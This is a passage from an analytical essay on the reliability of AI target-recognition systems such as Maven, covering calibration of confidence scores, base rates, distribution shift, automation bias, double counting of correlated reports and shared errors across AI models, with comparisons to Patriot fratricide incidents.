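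The British board could find the flaw in Patriot's profile by reading it, but Shaya had to suspect that the background mattered and then design a test for it. Investigators of a mistaken strike would also have to suspect the right cause, and they would need the original image and the exact version of the network that labeled it.

### From raw scores to a confidence score

For each image, the network computes a raw score for every category it has learned. These scores can be any numbers, positive or negative. A formula called softmax converts them into confidence scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. With three categories and raw scores z₁, z₂ and z₃, the confidence in the first category is

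p₁ = exp(z₁) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃)]

where exp(z) means the number e, about 2.718, to the power z. Suppose an object scores 4 for missile launcher, 2 for fuel truck and 1 for bus. The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, so the confidence in "missile launcher" is 54.6 divided by 64.7, or 84 percent.

Only the differences between the raw scores affect this result. Scores of −6, −8 and −9 would also give 84 percent, even if such low scores mean that the object resembles none of the three categories. The confidence scores also have to add up to 100 percent, so a network with no category for tractors will still divide the full 100 percent among launcher, truck and bus when it is shown a tractor.

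Shaya tested a milder version of this problem. The network trained on 30 vehicle types seen from two angles and ten other types seen from only one of those angles. When it was shown those ten from the other angle, 45 degrees away, it identified them correctly 9 percent of the time and mistook them for one of the 30 types 90 percent of the time. It did better, at 22 percent, when the training images showed none of the types from the second angle. The network had apparently learned to associate that angle with the 30 types. Shaya calls such errors confident, but the experiment recorded only which label the network chose, not its confidence score.

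### Calibration

A classifier is well calibrated when its confidence scores match how often its labels are correct. For example, about 84 percent of the labels it assigns with 84 percent confidence are correct. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) uses a stricter definition, in which the confidence for every category, not only the highest-scoring one, has to match how often that category is the true one.

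Calibration applies to groups of labels and can't show which individual labels are wrong. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Accuracy* that even a useless classifier can be well calibrated. If 30 percent of the vehicles in an area are military, a program that gives every vehicle a 30 percent chance of being military is perfectly calibrated, but it cannot tell an army truck from a delivery van.

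To measure calibration, researchers sort a classifier's labels into bins by confidence, such as 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.9 to 1. In each bin they compare the average confidence with the share of labels that were right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with more weight for fuller bins:

ECE = Σᵢ (nᵢ / N) × |accᵢ − confᵢ|

Here N is the total number of labels, nᵢ is the number in bin i, accᵢ is the share of those labels that were right, and confᵢ is their average confidence. Suppose 600 of 1,000 labels fall into a bin with an average confidence of 0.95, and 85 percent of them are right. The other 400 fall into a second bin with an average confidence of 0.70, and 65 percent of them are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.08. Because the formula ignores the direction of each gap, researchers often also report average confidence minus accuracy, which is positive for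 an overconfident classifier.

Neural networks are often overconfident, and engineers have a simple correction called temperature scaling. They divide the raw scores by the same number, the temperature T, before applying softmax. With T = 2, the scores 4, 2 and 1 become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the confidence in "missile launcher" falls from 84 to 63 percent. It is still the highest, so the label stays the same. Engineers choose T by running the classifier on labeled examples it was not trained on and finding the value that makes the true labels most probable. In *MUSE* (2026), a study of sensing with millimeter-wave radio signals, temperature scaling reduced the ECE by 45 to 70 percent on four data sets.

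The correction depends on the examples used to choose T. According to *Expectation Consistency Loss*, such methods assume that later cases will resemble those examples, and they work poorly when later cases differ.

### Rare targets and false alarms

Confidence scores can mislead even if every object looks just as it did in testing, because the mix of objects may differ. The base rate is the share of all observed objects that belong to the category in question. Over Iraq in 2003, the base rate for missiles was tiny, at nine among some 41,000 friendly sorties. Atherton, writing for Brookings, noted how hard it was to pick out the right targets among so many possible false ones, and a short calculation shows why.

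Suppose a classifier detects 95 percent of missiles and mislabels 0.1 percent of friendly aircraft as missiles. These rates are illustrative and do not describe Patriot. With 9 missiles and 41,000 friendly sorties, the classifier would detect about 8.6 missiles and raise 41 false alarms, so only about 17 percent of its alarms would be right. This calculation treats each sortie as one classification, although a radar would observe the same aircraft many times.

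The table applies the same two rates to a balanced test set and to an imaginary city where 100 of about 100,000 vehicles are missile launchers.

| Setting | Real targets | Other objects | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced test set | 10,000 | 10,000 | 9,500 | 10 | 99.9% |
| Iraq, 2003 | 9 | 41,000 | 8.6 | 41 | 17% |
| Imaginary city | 100 | 100,000 | 95 | 100 | 49% |

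The classifier is equally good in all three settings. Developers who calibrated it on the balanced set could truthfully report that 99.9 percent of its alarms were correct. But it would show the same confidence in Iraq, where five out of six alarms would be false.

Better detection would hardly help, because catching all nine missiles would raise the share of correct alarms only to 18 percent. For nine in ten alarms to be correct, the classifier could mislabel no more than about one aircraft in 43,000, a rate 43 times lower than in the example.

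Engineers can adjust the confidence scores if they know the new base rate, but in a war they may have to guess what share of a district's trucks carry missiles. Commanders can also raise the base rate by choosing where to search. Launchers make up a much larger share of the trucks at known missile bases than in a whole city, so a classifier's alarms will be more reliable if it scans only those bases. The alarms become less reliable as users extend the search to ordinary neighborhoods.

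### Confidence when conditions change

A change in the mix of objects is one kind of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a classifier was trained on and those it is used in. Another is a change in how the objects look. In 2021 the Air Force described an experimental program that had learned to recognize a surface-to-surface missile viewed at a slant. When its testers switched to a sensor that looked almost straight down on several missiles, it was right about 25 percent of the time but its confidence was 90 percent, according to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

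Lehmann and colleagues recently found the same pattern under more controlled conditions, in tests of 16 networks that classify satellite and aerial images by scene or land type. On clear images, the networks averaged 84 percent accuracy and had an ECE of about 0.04. The researchers then added artificial clouds at five levels. Average accuracy fell to 34 percent at the third level and to 15 percent at the fifth, where cloud covered the whole image. Confidence fell much less, and at the fifth level the networks' ECE ranged from 0.32 to 0.82. Artificial sensor noise did more damage than cloud, and motion blur did less.

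No classifier can recognize a field through solid cloud, so the low accuracy is unsurprising. The problem is that a user would have seen little sign of it in the confidence scores.

The standard corrections did not solve this. The researchers chose T using clear images, as an engineer preparing a system for use might have to. At the third level of cloud, the networks first trained on satellite or aerial images had an average ECE of 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after. Averaging the output of five separately trained classifiers helped somewhat at that level. A classifier based on a statistical method called a Gaussian process roughly halved the calibration error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images. Testing in good weather also gave almost no indication of which networks would be best calibrated in bad weather.

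These results may overstate the danger for a military system. The clouds were synthetic, the task was not to find weapons, and the researchers trained only a small final part of each network. Developers who expect clouds can include them in the training data. But they have to anticipate each change, because a correction fitted to one set of conditions does not account for others.

Radar works through clouds, but its images change greatly with the viewing angle. In Shaya's tests, accuracy averaged 57 percent when the new images were 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) warns that learned radar detectors tend to become overconfident when echoes differ from those in training. When that happens, operators can't use a detector's average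 confidence to estimate its accuracy in the field.

*Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (2026) compared programs that combine optical and radar images. One older program often gave wrong labels high confidence, but several newer ones were close to well calibrated, and the paper's proposed method remained so on cloudy scenes.

The language models that interpret Maven's detections can write that they are 90 percent sure, but this number is part of their text and need not match any internal calculation. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2025 or earlier. Their stated confidence averaged 88 percent, but only 79 percent of their answers were right. They were most overconfident on hard questions. In one task, they guessed a person's age at death and gave an average chance of 34 percent that the guess was within the narrowest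 range of years, when the true figure was about 10 percent. On easier tasks they were often underconfident.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, found large differences among 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. The two best models scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer's 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random among four answers and always stating 25 percent. A single volunteer with a minute per question is a weak human benchmark, but the comparison does show that overconfidence is not inevitable in a language model.

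Good calibration on one subject may not extend to another. In *CALIBER* (2026), training on mathematics problems improved calibration beyond those problems, but errors remained. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) reports that gains from add-on programs that estimate a model's confidence did not reliably carry over to unfamiliar coding and factual questions. After a change of language, a method in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) had an ECE of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the models' own word probabilities. None of these results establishes how well calibrated a model's confidence would be in an intelligence assessment, where the correct answer may remain unknown for months.

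### Maven's published accuracy

Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, according to Pentagon figures that Bloomberg published in 2024. Its accuracy fell below 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) repeats these figures.

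These figures describe models from 2024 or earlier, and developers have had more than two years to improve them. They are evidence that the early system had trouble when conditions changed, but they don't show how accurate Maven was in the 2026 war with Iran.

The accuracy figures also combine errors with different consequences. If Maven overlooks a missile launcher, the launcher survives, but if it labels a bus as a launcher, someone may attack the bus. At 60 percent accuracy, most of the mistakes could be of either kind. The figures don't show whether Maven's confidence scores fell along with its accuracy in bad weather. If they did, analysts could have set the doubtful labels aside, but if the scores stayed high, as in the Air Force test, analysts would have had to notice the problem some other way.

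### How people respond to machine advice

An analyst who examines the image independently can catch a high-confidence error. But people often rely too much on automated systems, which is called automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) says they may do so even when other information contradicts the system.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied how 9,000 adults in nine countries used advice when identifying aircraft. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then received advice, which was randomly right or wrong, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI program or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing.

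Participants changed 23 percent of their answers. The rate was less than two percentage points higher when the adviser was described as well tested. Participants' background in AI made more difference. After advice from the AI program, the estimated chance of a change was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25 percent for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge can make people trust AI without teaching them how it fails.

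The advice was sometimes right, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) measured mistaken changes separately. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier study. In rounds where participants could see enough to check the advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI 3.9 percent of the time, and the comparison group did so 9.0 percent of the time. Cadets also paid more attention to whether the adviser was well tested, changing 8.5 percent of their answers when it was and 4.6 percent when it was not.

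This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that military training made the difference. The public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was more familiar. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 percent correct in practice against the public's 52 percent, although adjusting for practice scores did not remove the gap between the groups.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45 percent of the time, which they interpret as aversion to algorithms. The figure probably exaggerates the aversion. The 236 cadets each played five easier rounds, and about four in nine rounds came with AI advice, for a total of about 524 easier rounds with advice. The analysis includes 516 rounds, close to that total, so it seems to count many in which a cadet had already chosen the right answer and had no reason to change it.

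In both experiments, "confidence" referred to how much testing the adviser had supposedly undergone, and neither displayed a numerical confidence score. The results therefore don't show whether analysts would give too much weight to a "90%" beside a label. The participants also judged only ten aircraft in a survey with nothing at stake, whereas a military analyst may review labels for hours and find nearly all of them correct.

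Long runs of correct labels could make analysts less likely to catch the remaining errors. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. This agrees with Hawley's view that people are poor at supervising machines that are almost always right. But a more accurate system may still be safer overall. In a hypothetical case, a classifier mislabels 40 of 100 objects and analysts catch 90 percent of the errors, missing four. If a better classifier mislabels only five and less attentive analysts catch half of those errors, they miss 2.5 on average.

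Display design may also matter. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Romeo and Conti (2025), *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, and write that the best designs encourage people to verify the output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, so an interface that gives reasons for a label is not necessarily safer.

### Testing and abstention

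The strongest argument for learned classifiers is that developers can test them on far more cases than Patriot's rules handled in combat. Shaya tested vehicle recognition on 77,791 images from unfamiliar places, while Patriot batteries fired in only about a dozen engagements in 2003. Engineers could in principle have replayed thousands of recorded tracks through Patriot's rules too, but developers of a learned classifier already have a large labeled collection because they need one for training. They can run every new version on the same images to check whether a correction has caused errors elsewhere.

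The tests cover only the conditions that someone thought to include. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* explains that militaries may have many images from overhead and few from other angles, and that pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles are hard to collect. Developers sometimes fill the gaps with artificial images, but simulated radar images still differ from real ones. Researchers may also not measure calibration. Lehmann and colleagues searched 152 papers on general-purpose models for satellite and aerial imagery and found none that reported it.

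Engineers can also let a learned classifier abstain by setting a confidence threshold of, say, 90 percent and sending every label below it to an analyst. *MUSE* describes another approach, in which the classifier lists every category that remains plausible. The classifier listed one category in 84.5 percent of cases and two or three in the rest, so the user can see which cases need more attention.

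Both methods depend on the confidence score falling when errors become more likely. On clear images, Lehmann and colleagues improved accuracy by setting aside the least confident tenth of the labels. Under heavy cloud the benefit almost disappeared, because many wrong labels had high confidence.

Shaya therefore suggests that the system send a radar image to an analyst, whatever its confidence score, if its angle differs too much from those in the training data. The system can make this comparison because it has the angle of each image. Developers could treat cloud cover, location or a new sensor in the same way. This would restore some of the advantages of Patriot's rules, since an inquiry could read the limit and recommend a stricter one. The rule would also create more work for analysts, and commanders who want hundreds of targets a day might be tempted to relax it.

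Air defense crews could already abstain by labeling a track "unknown," but the Gettysburg's crew still fired at two jets with that label. Abstaining protects people only if someone must resolve the uncertainty before an attack.

### What carries over from Patriot

The base-rate problem also applies to Maven, because the arithmetic is the same whether an engineer writes the rule or a program learns it from data. The problem may be worse for ground targets if software searches whole cities for a few launchers. Public sources don't give the false alarm rates or the mix of objects needed to calculate how often Maven's alarms are right.

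Patriot also operated under a kind of distribution shift in 2003, when the heavy missile attacks it was set up for never came. Distribution shift can affect a learned classifier in a different way, because the classifier may depend on a feature of its training images, such as the ground around a vehicle, that no one knew it was using.

The remedy applies less well to learned classifiers. The British board's proposal to narrow Patriot's profile was easy to understand. The equivalent for a classifier would be to train a new version and test it under the conditions of the accident, which investigators could do only if the military had kept the images and a record of those conditions.

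A low confidence score beside the missile symbol might have made the crew that shot down the Tornado hesitate. But a learned classifier might not have given a low score, because such scores are least dependable when an object is unexpectedly ambiguous, as when a jet resembles a missile. Before relying on a score in combat, a military would need to compare earlier scores with confirmed results from the same sensor, in similar places and weather.

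## How one wrong label gains support and reaches many users

In Central Command's account of the shootdown near Karbala, two Patriot batteries labeled the same Navy jet a missile, and their agreement made both batteries and their command center more confident. The second label should have added little confidence, because the batteries used the same kind of radar and rules and would probably make the same mistake. Maven combines far more reports than that command center did, and the risk of giving agreement too much weight grows with the number of reports.

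### Adding evidence in log-odds

Bayes' rule gives the correct way to combine reports. It starts from the odds that a target is real, meaning the chance that it is real divided by the chance that it isn't. Each report then multiplies those odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the report would be if the target were real. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

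log-odds after = log-odds before + log LR₁ + log LR₂ + log LR₃ …

The sum is correct only if the reports are independent given the truth, meaning that one mistaken report must not make another more likely, whether or not the target is real. Two good sensors will often agree because the launcher is there, which doesn't violate this condition. The sum is wrong when the sensors also tend to make the same mistake together.

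Suppose analysts think there is a 10 percent chance that a truck is a missile launcher, or odds of 1 to 9. They then receive three reports, each five times as likely if the truck is a launcher as if it is not. Multiplying the odds by five for each report gives 125 to 9, or a 93 percent chance. In natural logarithms, the same calculation is −2.20 + 3 × 1.61 = 2.63.

Now suppose all three reports go back to one satellite image. A classifier labeled the truck, an analyst's report cited the label, and a summary repeated the analyst's report. The image justifies multiplying the odds by five only once, which makes them 5 to 9, or a probability of 36 percent. The truck is probably harmless, but the display would show the label as nearly certain.

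Most real cases fall in between. Two sensors may share bad weather or a misleading angle but also have separate faults. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, model this with a source that forms one impression, which may be wrong, and issues several reports, each of which may garble it. The table applies their model to the truck, with each report right five times in six.

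| Correlation between errors in the reports | Chance that the truck is a launcher |
|---|---|
| 0 | 93% |
| 0.3 | 58% |
| 0.6 | 44% |
| 1 | 36% |

A correlation of only 0.3 removes more than half of what the two extra reports seemed to add.

### Double counting and covariance intersection

Engineers call this mistake double counting, and it has been a problem in sensor networks for decades. It can happen even when every link works, unlike track-number and data-link faults, which attach a report to the wrong aircraft or lose it. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists the usual reasons: two data streams share a source of noise, rely on the same map, or already contain each other's measurements.

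The last of these can reinforce itself. *State Estimation* (2026) describes agents that take turns sending each other their estimates and treat each message as new evidence. For example, two radars might each locate an aircraft with a typical error of 100 meters. The first sends its estimate to the second, which combines it with its own and sends the result back, and so on. After five messages, the receiving radar's computer would calculate an error of 28 meters, but the true error would be about 73 meters because neither radar has taken another measurement.

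Covariance intersection is the standard remedy when nobody knows how strongly two estimates depend on each other. For estimates x₁ and x₂ with variances P₁ and P₂ (the squares of their typical errors), it computes

1/P = ω/P₁ + (1 − ω)/P₂

x = P × [ω x₁/P₁ + (1 − ω) x₂/P₂]

where ω is a weight between 0 and 1, usually the one that makes P smallest. Because the weights add up to 1, the method never counts more than one full estimate's worth of evidence. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives the example of two estimates that both have a variance of 1. Treating them as independent would halve the variance, while covariance intersection leaves it at 1. The two radars would go on reporting an error of 100 meters however many messages they exchanged.

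If the original variances don't understate the error, the method won't either, but it can greatly overstate it. In a numerical example in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Robust Fusion and Kalman Filtering Under Unknown Correlations* (2016), the guaranteed bound was very conservative.

The equivalent for identity labels is to average the log-odds that each report would justify alone, instead of adding the evidence up. Each report about the truck justifies a probability of 36 percent, so the average is also 36 percent. That is correct if the three reports are copies of one report, but far too low if they are independent. A staff that always averaged would discard the agreement between, say, a radar image and an intercepted radio call, which may be the best evidence it ever gets. Planners therefore have a good reason to add reports up, but they need to know when it is safe.

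Engineers can check whether they have missed a correlation by comparing a system's claimed errors with its actual ones, as the textbook recommends. This is easy for an aircraft, because a new echo arrives within seconds, but for a building they may learn the truth only after the strike, if at all.

### Learned fusion and returning summaries

A learned fusion program trains on past cases with known answers and gives less weight to sources that tended to be wrong together, so an engineer doesn't need to write down which sources depend on each other. Shao and colleagues cite one such program, IFNet, which learns its weights when the correlation between sensors is unknown.

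What the program learns about its sources holds only while they keep the same relationship to one another. If two suppliers had separate satellites during training and later buy images from the same one, the program will still count them as two. Each feed would look normal by itself, so a check for unusual inputs could easily miss the change. Maven's feeds change quickly. In *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), the Pentagon's AI chief told Congress that Maven teams had added new sources of intercepted signals during the war with Iran and had met requests for commercial data in under 24 hours. Nobody can collect enough confirmed cases in a day to learn how a new source's errors relate to those of the old ones.

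Language models also combine evidence, and some now do it very well when told how the reports are related. Shao and colleagues gave four models thousands of artificial cases and stated exactly how the reports in each case depended on one another. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighed agreeing reports almost perfectly. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, counted three copies of a report as 2.9 independent reports, while GPT-6 Luna gave agreeing reports too little weight. An instruction to count each source once helped Haiku with copies, but it made Opus and Sol less accurate when the reports were independent, because they followed it and discarded good evidence.

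An intelligence file rarely states how its documents depend on one another. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, tested older models on false claims about invented people, so the models could rely only on the reports. Llama 3.2, a small model, accepted 6 percent of the claims after one report and 71 percent after three identical reprints credited to different outlets. For phi4, the share rose from 21 to 90 percent. The researchers then added a note that all the reports were reprints of one story. Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped accepting the claims altogether, but the note made no significant difference to Llama 3.2 or phi4.

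Software can remove copies before they reach a model, but it has trouble detecting paraphrases. Metales and colleagues' text-matching program linked 92 percent of lightly edited reprints to their originals. When three language models reworded 200 articles each, the program linked none of the reworded versions to their originals.

Maven can draft summaries and search libraries of intelligence reports, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. If someone files a summary in the same library, a later search may retrieve it alongside the report it came from. The two documents would have different wording, dates and authors but be based on the same observation. No public source shows that this has happened in Maven, or that the system has a rule to prevent it.

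Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, measured how far such loops can shift a model's estimates. They gave two small models a single observation, followed by eight reports that only relayed it. The models' estimates moved by about one unit of log-odds on average, enough to raise a probability from 36 to 60 percent. Training the models on cases in which relayed reports should change nothing cut the drift by about 90 percent, and the models still responded to new observations. But every report in the experiment came with a record of which earlier reports it derived from, and the researchers did not address how to find that out.

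A model may not use such a record even when it has one. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) found that models checking medical claims could recognize that several papers described the same trial and still give them too much weight. Reviewers of medical research have long linked all the papers from one trial and counted the trial once, which helps prevent this error.

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) produces Maven's computer-vision models. According to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, it puts a notice on machine-generated intelligence that specifies which steps were automatic, such as image analysis or distribution. Readers can then ask more questions about the product, but judging by the public description, the notice seems to cover only how the agency made it. To avoid counting the same evidence twice, readers would also need to know which original images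 the product rests on and which other reports used them.

Metales and colleagues found that grouping reports by apparent origin is worth the effort even when the grouping is imperfect. They inserted claims into about 15,000 real news articles and showed the language model phi4 only one report from each detected group. The share of planted false claims it accepted fell from around 60 percent to 9 percent for copies and 14 percent for paraphrases, while it accepted only slightly fewer true claims. The method did not solve the problem of separate outlets agreeing on the same lie without copying each other.

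### From one crew to tens of thousands of users

A Patriot crew's wrong label endangered aircraft within range of its own missiles or those of any unit that received its tracks. A wrong label in Maven can appear on maps around the world. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, said in May 2025 that Maven had 20,000 active users, more than twice as many as in January (Whitworth 2025, *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*). Based on Palantir's claim that the user base doubles every six months, CSIS estimated that Maven would have about 80,000 users a year later.

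That estimate is uncertain because Whitworth was counting users of NGA's imagery program, who reached it through more than 35 different tools, while CSIS applied the figure to the Maven Smart System. In May 2026, Stanley gave Congress a lower number for the platform, "over 50 thousand." He may have been repeating the January count, since the total had passed 100,000 by September. An account also doesn't mean that someone is watching. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Announcement of Maven Smart System Licensing for Marine Corps* explains that the August 2025 license provided accounts for everyone assigned or attached to the commands it covered.

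The number of people looking at the part of the map with a wrong label matters more than the total number of users. Stanley described hundreds of users working with shared material at the same time. If they all accept a label because it is on the map, their agreement adds no evidence that it is correct. A commander who asks several offices and gets the same answer can still mistake that agreement for confirmation.

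Analysts had a better chance of finding a contradiction before Maven, because anyone who moved between the older systems it replaced might have noticed that two disagreed. It is hard to judge how much protection has been lost, because some of those systems may have drawn on the same sources. The older systems were also so slow and awkward that analysts spent most of their time gathering data.

### Many errors at once

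Sharing one classifier changes how errors cluster, even if the average number of errors stays the same. American forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. If each label for that many targets had a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the expected number of wrong labels would be 10, whether or not the errors were correlated.

If the errors are independent, the standard deviation, a measure of how far a typical day departs from the average, is about 3. Most days would bring between 7 and 13 wrong labels. If the errors are fully shared, every label is right on 99 days out of 100 and all 1,000 are wrong on the other day. The average is still 10, but the standard deviation is about 100. For n labels, an error rate p and a correlation ρ between errors, the formula is

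standard deviation = √( n p (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) ρ] )

| Correlation ρ | Expected wrong labels | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |

The last row is unlikely in practice, because a classifier that mistakes one model of water tanker for a launcher will still be right about most other things. But even the correlation of 0.01 in the second row, which is too low for most tests to detect, triples the standard deviation.

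Shared errors make the average number of wrong strikes much harder to learn, so the difference between these cases matters even to someone who cares only about that average. With independent errors, a review of the first day's strikes would find about ten mistakes and reveal the error rate. With fully shared errors, there is a 60 percent chance of seeing 50 days in a row without a mistake. After such a run, commanders would reasonably conclude that the system was excellent, and they might loosen the checks just before the bad day.

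### How often AI models make the same mistake

Using several models would help if they made different mistakes, but language models often make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

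Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, translated this into a number of independent opinions. For k models whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the formula is

effective number = k / [1 + (k − 1) ρ]

Kohli had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, adding more models could not raise that number above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time, while independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer. Human annotators did better and were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges, depending on the data.

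Other tests also found that AI models tend to share errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten AI judges were worth 3.5 independent ones, and that differences in model family, prompt wording or training seed did not account for the shared errors. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a project that labels products for online shops, 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth 2.6 independent ones. The correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so switching to another developer's model helped only a little. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people in earlier research.

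Whether a panel is still worth using depends on the task. The *SynthAVE* panel beat each of its members, but in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84 percent of the time, while the best single model was right 91 percent of the time. At least one model had the right answer to 98 percent of the questions, but the vote provided no way to identify which one.

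Some of the measured correlation probably comes from the tests. If nine models all disagree with the official answer to an ambiguous question, the official answer may be wrong. Kohli tried to allow for this by grouping questions by how much people disagreed about them, but this explained only 7 percent of the panel's shortfall against independent judges. Many of the models in these experiments are a year or more old, although Kim and colleagues' result on accuracy gives little reason to expect newer ones to differ more from one another.

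The bigger uncertainty is whether the figures apply to sensors. Two language models have read much of the same text, but a camera and a radar measure different physical properties. Cloud blocks the camera but not the radar, and a painted decoy may fool only the camera. Their errors could therefore be much less correlated than those of two language models. This advantage shrinks if the same analysts labeled both sets of training images, or if both classifiers take their list of suspected sites from the same old database. A language model that reads the detections may also adopt a mistake more readily if it already rates it as plausible. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies such mistakes as the most dangerous kind of error in a source. No public study reports error correlations between Maven's classifiers.

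### When more users help

However, a mistake on a shared map has many more chances of being noticed than one on a single crew's display, and one correction can fix it for everyone. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado had nobody else looking at its display. If 300 people look at a wrong label and each has an independent 1 percent chance of noticing the error, there is a 95 percent chance that at least one of them will.

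The calculation depends on viewers having separate information. Three hundred people who see only the same symbol have no more reason to doubt it than one person does. People in the field often know more than the symbol shows, especially about their own side. An officer who sees a hostile symbol where her own trucks are parked will know it is wrong. Adding users should therefore protect better against fratricide than against strikes on civilians, because hospital and school staff don't have Maven accounts and can't see a wrong label to correct it.

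There are also too many labels for users to check them all. Whitworth spoke of millions of detections a day in 2025. Even two million would have meant 100 a day for each of the 20,000 users, and many accounts now belong to people who work on supplies or budgets. Labels on prominent targets will get plenty of attention, but others may not be seen by a person until someone proposes a strike.

A user who notices a mistake needs a way to correct the shared record. On the Gettysburg, if Eyer's sources are right, people recognized the friendly jet but could not get the message to the captain in time. Analysts already validate Maven's labels. DefenseScoop's *Maven Smart System* page reports that Marines now have to file situation reports through an app inside the platform, which could add information that no sensor collects. Public sources don't specify which users can change or challenge a label,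 or who settles a disagreement. Letting everyone change labels would be a mistake, because users can be wrong when the computer is right. On the Vincennes, the computer correctly showed the aircraft climbing, and the crew would have changed that to a descent.

Finally, the correction has to reach everyone who might act on the old label. Maven is well suited to this because its users share one live map, so a changed symbol can appear on every screen. The Air Force did something similar by simpler means after Lieutenant White's death, when it withdrew every Patriot battery's authority to fire without approval. But labels are also copied into briefing slides, target lists and written summaries, and a Maven feature automatically sends approved products to allied networks. Changing the map does not change those copies. An analyst's correction can also fail to reach the target record, as reportedly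 happened before the strike on the school at Minab in Iran.

Recalling a wrong label therefore requires the same record of origins that prevents double counting. Counting evidence correctly means tracing a summary back to its original image, while recalling a label means starting from the image and finding every summary, list and recommendation that used it. If the classifier itself is faulty, the search has to cover every label it produced. Whitworth said that units in the field can now train their own image models in hours or days instead of months. That speeds up repairs and may make errors less alike across the force, but it also leaves more versions to track down when one turns out to be wrong. American forces in the Iran campaign struck a target about every four minutes, so strikes would have continued during such a search.

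## Whether slower, deliberate targeting catches wrong labels

The crews that shot down the Tornado and the Iranian airliner had between one and about four minutes to decide. Many of the targets on a Maven map are buildings, which planners can study for weeks. In what the military calls deliberate targeting, forces plan attacks on targets that analysts have developed and reviewed in advance, rather than responding to what has just appeared. The strongest argument against the air defense analogy is that a frightened crew may believe a wrong label for a minute, but lawyers, intelligence agencies and a planning staff should catch it when each has days to examine it.

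Planners can also ask for a new satellite image, telephone someone who knows the town, or postpone a decision on a doubtful site, often with little downside. They don't have to take over from a machine within seconds, which Hawley thought people do poorly.

Reviewers could have caught the wrong labels that led American bombs to hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and, apparently, an American missile to hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab in 2026. In both cases, people or systems inside the American government reportedly held information that contradicted the label. If the objection were right, the few wrong labels that survive deliberate targeting would be ones that no reviewer could have caught.

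### Checks in the joint targeting cycle

American doctrine describes targeting as a cycle. Commanders set objectives, analysts develop targets, and planners match weapons to them. The commander then decides what to attack, units carry out the attack, and analysts assess the results. Most checks on a target's identity come in the development phase. The Joint Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016) sets them out in detail, although the Pentagon may have changed some since.

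Any command or agency can nominate a site. Analysts then build an electronic folder with the site's location, function, description and sources, and an independent reviewer checks it against the standards. The site becomes a candidate target if the folder passes; otherwise the reviewer returns the folder to its author with comments.

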